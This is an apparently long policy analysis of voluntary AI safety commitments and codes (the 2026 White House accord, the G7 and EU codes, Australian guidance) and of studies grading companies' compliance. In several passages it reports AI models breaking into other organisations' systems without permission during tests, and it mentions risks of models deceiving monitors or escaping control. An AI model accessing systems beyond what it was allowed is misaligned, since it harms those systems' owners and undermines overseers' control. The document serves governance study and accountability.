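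A more serious weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to stop nine out of ten requests for help with hacking, and the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended without anyone asking whether nine out of ten is enough. A company with a modest aim can therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious aim. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors of AI controls something similar to work with.

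The promise about hacking is different because it concerns what models do. Read literally, it is an output standard with a limit of zero, which a company breaks the first time one of its models gets into a system in a way nobody intended. The signatories had good reason to include it, because before the signing Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

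But the accord does not specify who counts such incidents or what should happen after one. A company could also argue that it promised good controls and that no control is perfect. Outsiders would mostly depend on the company to report incidents.

The signatories declared that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish what the auditors find. If an auditor concludes that a company's monitoring is poor, the auditor reports to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes it. The accord sets no deadline for the fix, and customers and the public may never learn about the problem or how long it lasted.

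### The deadlines of December 2026

Within a week of the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, its subsidiary, and agreed dates for the accord's promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which the White House published that evening.

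| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team, but not what powers it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names an auditor, but not how much the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap appears, and how specific it is |
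| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

The dates are an improvement. In September, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking, and nobody could prove otherwise. After 31 December, such a company will be late. But every item in the table is a process measure. The December deadline covers only hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet all five deadlines before its auditor had examined a single model.

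Accounts of the meeting differ on how firm the promises are. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) describes the deadlines as firm, while *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies "will aim" to meet these measures. In Stan's list, "aim" applies only to the January board meeting. A company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has, strictly speaking, kept its promise. For the other items, the difference matters less in practice because there is no penalty for missing any of them.

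The December promise about hacking is also easier to keep than the September one, in which the companies said they would make sure their models did not get into systems in unintended ways. They now have until the end of the year to publish a process for putting controls in place to prevent this. The new promise doesn't cancel the old one, but only the new one has a deadline, and a company can meet it by publishing a document. Faisal notes that the companies have no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice.

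According to Faisal, nobody has yet defined the "critical areas" in which the new controls will monitor models. This claim rests on one small outlet's account, and the September text does list cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. The December plans add roadmaps for the first two. But the list is not complete, so a company could leave out, say, a model's ability to deceive its own monitors, and neither its auditor nor the task force could point to a clause requiring the company to include it.

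The government task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, a group that represents the industry, instead of contacting each one separately. That could help the companies agree on common standards.

### The case for the accord and the case against it

Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the companies would eventually do more and that "this is a start". The companies added dates within ten weeks, at the December meeting, which gives his argument some support. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but warned that other questions about governing advanced AI remain unanswered.

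A supporter could add that the arrangements the accord asks for take time to build under any system of rules. If Congress requires audits, companies that already have auditors, internal teams and board committees will be able to comply sooner. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law may make sense.

Trump defended self-policing by saying that outsiders find it very hard to examine such complex models. This is partly right, because few people outside the companies have the skills and computing power to test a frontier model thoroughly. But the external audits in the third layer will be of little use if outsiders cannot understand the models, and if auditors can, government inspectors could presumably learn to do so too.

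Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when restraint is against their interests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. He believes this race drives companies to make unsafe decisions and leaves the American public to bear the consequences.

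Events at OpenAI illustrate the two sides' disagreement. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before one of its systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, according to emails the newspaper saw, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

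Under the accord, worried employees could turn to an internal team, and an outside auditor and a board committee might also hear of the problem. This would arguably make such warnings harder to ignore. But on this account, OpenAI's executives already had the warnings and were in a hurry. The accord would help in a similar case only if the board committee was willing to delay a release the executives wanted, and it includes no rule about when the committee should do so.

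Trump also did not suggest that the government would step in if a committee failed to act. When asked about enforcement, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, and talked about catching people who use the models for harm. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their products.

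The race that worries Pascal also extends beyond the six signatories. Microsoft and Amazon, which both joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. A signatory that delays a model to fix problems its auditor found could lose customers to an unaudited competitor.

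## What do codes of conduct ask of AI companies?

A company can join a code of conduct that it did not help to negotiate. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord of September 2026, but both have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Codes differ most in what a company has to do after it joins. Companies that follow Australia's guidance don't have to report to anyone. Those that follow the G7's code can answer a public questionnaire, and those that sign the EU's code have to send a regulator their reasons for releasing their most advanced models.

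### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, agreed its code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists 11 actions, on subjects such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to tell whether companies were taking these actions, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025, according to its *Shaping trustworthy AI*.

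CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the topics companies are asked about: identifying risks, information security, transparency, governance, marking AI-made content, safety research, and advancing "human and global interests". Most of these also appear in the 2023 White House commitments. Each company writes its own answers, and the OECD publishes them in full under the company's name.

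The OECD published answers from 19 organisations in April 2025 (*A milestone in international AI transparency*) and had 25 reports by the time it analysed the first round (*Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu. Some others were small advisory, research and educational institutions, so fewer than 25 developers of advanced AI took part.

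The OECD found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate them, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). But the analysis relies on companies' voluntary reports about themselves, so a developer with poor practices could decline to take part. It also cannot show whether the code caused any of these steps, because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar promises to the White House before the code existed.

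The OECD says that listing a company does not mean endorsing or certifying it, and that taking part doesn't show that a company complies with any other set of rules.

Suppose a company answers that experts attack each of its new models before release and that it fixes any serious problems they find. A reader learns that the company says it has such a process. That has some value, because an employee who knows that one model skipped the tests can point to a false public statement. But the reader doesn't learn how long the experts had, what they found, what the company counts as "serious", or whether it has ever delayed a release. The company could write the same answer whether it gave two experts an afternoon or twenty experts three months.

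Repeated answers could be more useful, since a reader could see whether a company had dropped a practice. The OECD encourages yearly updates and launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026. Companies that used it by 1 September will appear in the next planned analysis. Because the questionnaire changed, some differences between a company's 2025 and 2026 answers may not reflect changes in practice.

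### Australia's ten guardrails become six practices

Australia's government published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* in September 2024. Its ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or use AI include testing systems and keeping records. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote in *The legal landscape for AI in Australia* that the standard "does not seek to create new legal obligations". It was meant to help organisations comply with laws that already applied to them.

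In October 2025, thirteen months later, the government replaced the ten guardrails with six practices. The department's *Guidance for AI Adoption* describes this as streamlining after further work with industry. The law firm Allens notes in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) that the new guidance also adds detailed steps for carrying out the practices and covers what developers should do. These additions mean the change did not simply weaken the standard, and a small business may well find the shorter list, now with instructions, easier to follow.

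The guardrails' quick replacement makes their effect hard to study. Researchers had about a year to find out how many organisations followed the guardrails, and whether those organisations had fewer problems with AI, before the list changed.

The Australian government had also proposed mandatory guardrails. White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* calls the early replacement of the voluntary standard "somewhat surprising" and says it puts the status of the mandatory guardrails in question. Canada's 2023 voluntary code was a stopgap for a law that never passed. In both countries, companies had reason to take the voluntary text seriously because a binding one might follow, but that reason weakens when the binding text is delayed or abandoned.

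### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU, by contrast, passed the AI Act first, in 2024. The code of practice followed as one way to comply with the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The EU already had codes on hate speech and disinformation for online platforms.

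The code applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. It has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form on which companies document their models, and the copyright chapter helps them write a policy for complying with copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the AI Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

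The experts who led the work on the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They ask the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most capable models.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

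A company that offers its models in the EU has to obey the AI Act whether or not it signs the code. A signatory can show compliance by following the code, which the European Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the matters in that chapter. xAI opted out of the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on those subjects.

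A company that refuses to sign the code may still have to follow its contents. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, now expects a company to have signed the code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he has seen the requests they receive. If he is right, the regulator uses the code to assess even the companies that rejected it.

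### From a risk to a release decision

Signatories of the safety chapter promise to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to apply it to each model before release. Most of these companies already had frontier safety frameworks, but the code specifies what steps a framework must contain.

**Identifying risks.** Every signatory has to assess four risks: that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; that people lose control of the model; that it enables large-scale cyberattacks; and that it manipulates large populations or important decision-makers. The company also has to consider other possible risks and decide for itself which of them are systemic. The code lists non-consensual sexual images as an example of these other risks. xAI could therefore have followed this step and still concluded that the kind of abuse Grok later produced was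 not a systemic risk.

The EU has since legislated against such images. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that from 2 December 2026 an amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that generate explicit content about people without their consent.

The company then tests the model for each risk, using methods that are at least state of the art, and works out scenarios in which the harm could happen. It has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Two companies that both write "moderate" may have very different probabilities of disaster in mind, and nobody can later check the word against what happened.

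**Deciding what is acceptable.** For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers of danger, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

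A company about to release a model with some skill at hacking might define three tiers of capability: exploiting flaws that are already public, finding new flaws in common software, and breaking into a well-defended network without human help. If tests put the model in the second tier, the company might decide that this is acceptable as long as a classifier blocks most requests for attacks, and release the model. A competitor with the same tiers and test results might decide that no second-tier model should be public. Both would have followed the code, provided that each gave a serious justification.

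| Step | What the code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four risks that everyone must assess | Which other risks are systemic |
| Test the model | A minimum quality for the tests | Which tests to run |
| Estimate harm | That the estimate covers both likelihood and severity | Whether to give a number or a word |
| Define tiers | That they are measurable and that the model has not reached at least one | Where each tier begins |
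| Add a safety margin | What kinds of error it must allow for | How large it is |
| Release or hold back | No release while a risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |

The company thus sets its own limit, as it does under the Seoul commitments of 2024. The code restricts the choice somewhat more, because the tiers must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Article 55 of the Act also backs the code, so the AI Office could in principle tell a signatory that its justification is too weak. But the code contains no figure for the AI Office to cite.

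The chapter comes closest to a common standard in its rules against model theft. Companies must protect their models against, among others, a group roughly as capable as ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They cannot choose to prepare only for a weaker attacker. The chapter could have set a similar standard for misuse, such as a limit on how much help with a weapon a public model may give a novice, but it leaves that to the companies.

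### What companies must show, and to whom

The code exceeds the voluntary commitments most in what companies must report. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that justifies the release in detail. The report includes the results of all relevant tests and, for each test, at least five randomly chosen prompts with the model's answers. Random selection keeps a company from showing only reassuring examples.

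The company also has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For instance, it might write that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable as long as no one finds a universal jailbreak. If someone finds one, the company has to update the report and can't easily claim that the discovery makes no difference. For its most capable models, it generally has to send an updated report every six months regardless of whether such conditions occur.

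The public gets much less than this, because companies publish only a summary of their frameworks and reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. As under the Seoul commitments, an outsider can check that a company has tiers but might not see the test results.

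After releasing a model, companies have to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do as well as how often it refuses. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A company doesn't have to provide this access if its model counts as "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process.

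Companies must also have outside evaluators test their models before release. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exceptions, which apply when the model is similarly safe to another model or when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter in fields like biological weapons, where few people have both the expertise and the necessary clearance.

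The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Under the code, a board committee should oversee risk management, executives in charge of research or products should be responsible for the risks their work creates, a separate executive should monitor those risks, and an auditor or similar person should assure the board that the system is adequate. The White House accord of 2026 has a similar structure, but to prevent conflicts of interest, the EU code adds that the executive who monitors the risks must not also run the business that creates them.

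Companies have apparently found this part hard to interpret. In October 2026 the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published a report on how to read it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that the definition of responsibilities needs clarification most, and it offers a detailed checklist. A checklist makes it easier to tell whether a company has assigned each role, but it doesn't measure whether the person in the role ever stops a release.

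### Reports instead of performance indicators

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, contains no key performance indicators, which are figures that show how well a company is meeting an aim, such as the share of attacks its safeguards block. The drafters decided not to require every signatory to calculate the same few figures, and sharpened the commitments on reporting instead. They told readers not to expect any such indicators in the final code.

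The final safety chapter has none either. Nearly all its numbers are deadlines, minimum numbers of documents or examples, and periods for keeping records. For example, a company has to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement, but no rule limits the number of breaches.

The drafters' substitute, a long report with random examples, can reveal a danger that no one had thought to make an indicator for. But the AI Office cannot compare two companies' reports to see which model is safer, because each company chooses its own tests and tiers. It also can't easily tell whether a company is improving, unless the company happens to repeat the same tests on each new model.

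### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

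The AI Office has few people to use its enforcement powers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's safety unit and warned that the EU would have to pay much more than usual to attract them.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the recipients. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. The questions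 are mostly about process. Companies can ignore the OECD's questionnaire, but they have to answer the AI Office's requests and risk a fine if they ignore a repeated one.

The first test of the safety rules came in summer 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude broke into other organisations during tests. Both companies had signed the whole code. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from "a corporate blog post". Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, which is consistent with Benifei's complaint if the notification came after the blog post.

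OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it asked for more, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since. An incident count would be an output measure, and the AI Office had to ask for it separately because the companies' earlier answers had evidently not established the number.

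On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not fined anyone over the incidents.

Some critics think the regulator depends too much on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training. The AI Office has the legal power to do this, since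 it can test models itself, but with 36 people it could probably check only a few claims about each model.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Act might still apply because the companies may have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

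The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have fallen short of the code during tests that the Act does not cover. If so, the Commission could criticise them but probably could not fine them, because its power to fine comes from the Act.

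## Do companies keep the promises they make?

AI companies have visibly broken some promises, for example by missing a deadline to publish a safety framework. More often, outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept a promise. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments companies made to it in 2023, so academics and campaign groups have tried to monitor them, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

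### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of those commitments. It covers the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to report publicly on new models became seven indicators, and the promise to reward people who report flaws became two. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the wording describes. The researchers stopped collecting information on 31 December 2024 and left out leaks, news reports and outside analyses.

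OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.3% in the results section of the published paper, but other versions and abstracts give 52%, 53% or 54%. The average also depends on the weighting. Each indicator is worth one point, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much as rewards for reporting flaws. According to a table in the longer version of the paper, the average would be 49% if all eight commitments counted equally.

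Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Both figures count Palantir, a data analytics company, as a zero, but the table in the longer version gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave 10 companies at zero. The researchers point out that some signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

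Companies did best on marking AI-made images and sound, averaging 92%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes watermarking as a strength and weight security as a weakness, but the scoring exaggerates the contrast. Eight of the 16 companies make no image or audio models, and the researchers automatically gave each of them all four points for marking. Without those 32 points, the overall average would be 50%.

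The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership can earn a company two of the 30 points, because the forum lets companies share information about risks, but that accounts for only a fifth of the gap. The members are also among the largest developers, so they have more models to write about and more staff to do the writing. The scores cannot show whether joining the forum changed the members' behavior.

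### One indicator, from promise to score

An employee could steal a model's weights, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. The companies therefore promised the White House "a robust insider threat detection program", in line with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues measured this promise with one indicator, which a company satisfies if its public documents show that it has such a programme.

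Two researchers scored each company independently, and each recorded a source and a quotation. Adobe scored zero because they found no relevant evidence. Amazon also scored zero because they found nothing specific to Nova, its main family of models, although a company of its size may well watch for thieves in general. Anthropic got the point because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, mentions an insider risk programme. According to the published paper, neither OpenAI nor any other company got it.

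This score depended little on whether the programme was "robust". Anthropic earned its point with a document that mentions a programme, and the indicator does not measure whether the programme would catch anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic would presumably keep its point, because the programme still exists.

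The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it agreed. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so many of these decisions were hard. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. For example, Meta got the point for "protecting children" because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

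### What a zero means

A company can score zero because it broke its promise, or because it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only the promise about public reporting obliges companies to publish evidence, so a company could keep the other seven and still score close to zero on them. It may have a good reason not to publish details of its security, since they could help a thief.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless count non-disclosure against a company. They argue that companies made these promises in public and have said they support transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. Companies can also raise their scores by publishing more. Each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

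Counting silence as a failing also avoids rewarding companies for publishing less. If the researchers had left out every indicator on which a company was silent, a company that documented four actions and said nothing about the other 26 would have scored 100%, and it could have protected that score by publishing as little as possible. But when silence counts as a failing, the score measures how much a company has documented, so an average of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises.

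Some companies have published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, and the researchers did not always accept them. Meta counted its published material about its models' capabilities and limits as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what is already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting flaws, but did not say that it covers the company's AI systems.

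Companies sometimes disclose more when journalists ask. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Meta admitted a year after the first companies signed that it did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, which the commitments list as something to test. Meta added that it did test models for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

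The same article quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who said that OpenAI's programme of rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on the promise to offer such rewards. OpenAI may have widened its programme by then, or the assessors may have read the promise differently. Stein-Perlman thought a programme with many exclusions "arguably complies" with the promise's vague wording.

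### The elections accord of 2024

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight promises, including detecting such content, responding to it and being open with the public about their efforts. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results a year later.

The signatories had three chances to report on their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website invited updates for September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other chances. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight promises, or about five.

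The reviewers rated each promise as met, partly met, or not met, based on what the company reported. They accepted every claim as true and kept each company's best rating from its three chances, but still rated many promises as only partly met because the reports were vague. For example, X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific action.

When the centre itself asked companies to address each numbered promise, their replies varied a great deal. Amazon (2025) described its testing and the invisible watermarks in its AI-made images and videos, but did not mention elections. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, replied on the day of the request by pointing to an update it had already published.

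The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) also rates a promise "not met" when a company doesn't report on it. Companies that never submitted a report account for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings, and reports that left out a promise account for the rest. Anthropic, for instance, covered seven of the eight promises in its letter to Warner and got a "not met" for the missing one, on public education.

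A company's rating can depend on how fully it describes its work. In its website update, Google wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, and the reviewers rated its promise on public education as partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google described election information panels and €25 million for media literacy programmes, and the reviewers rated the same promise as met.

The review found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. It could not determine whether the accord had helped, because it could not compare 2024 with a year in which companies had made no such promises. The accord covered only the 2024 elections. In June 2026, Verified Voting (2026), a nonprofit that works on election technology, published an open letter asking technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to issue regular transparency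 reports.

### Grading the frontier safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, graded 12 companies on the text of their frontier safety frameworks (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 25% means the framework addresses the criterion with little detail, and 75% means it does so thoroughly, with minor gaps.

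The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than loose ones ("we may consider").

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere was lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop their methods. A company that copied the best practice already adopted by any of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

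The frameworks did especially badly on stating how much risk a company will accept, with all 12 companies scoring below 25%. A company could state this as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for hacking, and even a description in words could earn some credit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk, so the low scores may be partly due to missing science as well as reluctance. But companies also scored badly on things that need no new science. Seven of the 12 got 0% for internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

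SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, so it is not a neutral judge of that framework. G42 came third with 24%. The researchers disclose their involvement and have published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42. The standard comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, so companies that prefer another approach to risk may object to it.

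The study also grades whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good. A company that sets a precise danger threshold can score well even if the threshold is so high that a model would do damage before reaching it. A careful company that writes little down would score poorly.

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

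| Company | Wang and colleagues: documented White House promises | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

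OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because Wang and colleagues looked for some evidence that a company had taken a step, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a thorough commitment by the standards of a dangerous industry. Anthropic and OpenAI come first in all three assessments, which makes their lead fairly convincing, though less so than if the assessments were independent, because the assessors read many of the same documents.

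All nine companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade there, a D+.

Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI answered it for every earlier edition but not this one. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't answer can lose marks. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could handle its current models carefully and still reject that ban.

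Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models like its own. The company argued that businesses that download such models can add the controls they need, and that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone.

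Mistral's argument is somewhat persuasive for indicators that reward central control, such as whether a company protects its model's safeguards from later retraining. But the argument doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since a company can give away its models and still publish how it tests them.

### Missing and late documents

Stelling and colleagues report that six companies had still not published a framework in December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute still urged Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish one.

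xAI published a framework but did not follow it. The company had promised to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version, which xAI released in August, no longer contained them. Someone who read only the final version would not know that xAI had once proposed a limit its own model went past.

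Anthropic has admitted smaller breaches. When it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month limit. Anthropic said the delay had allowed better tests, and it extended the limit to six months so staff would not have to rush. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. That could matter more than the delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than a minimal risk.

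Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic published them. A company that missed its tests by three months and said nothing would look better.

### Promises that companies rewrote

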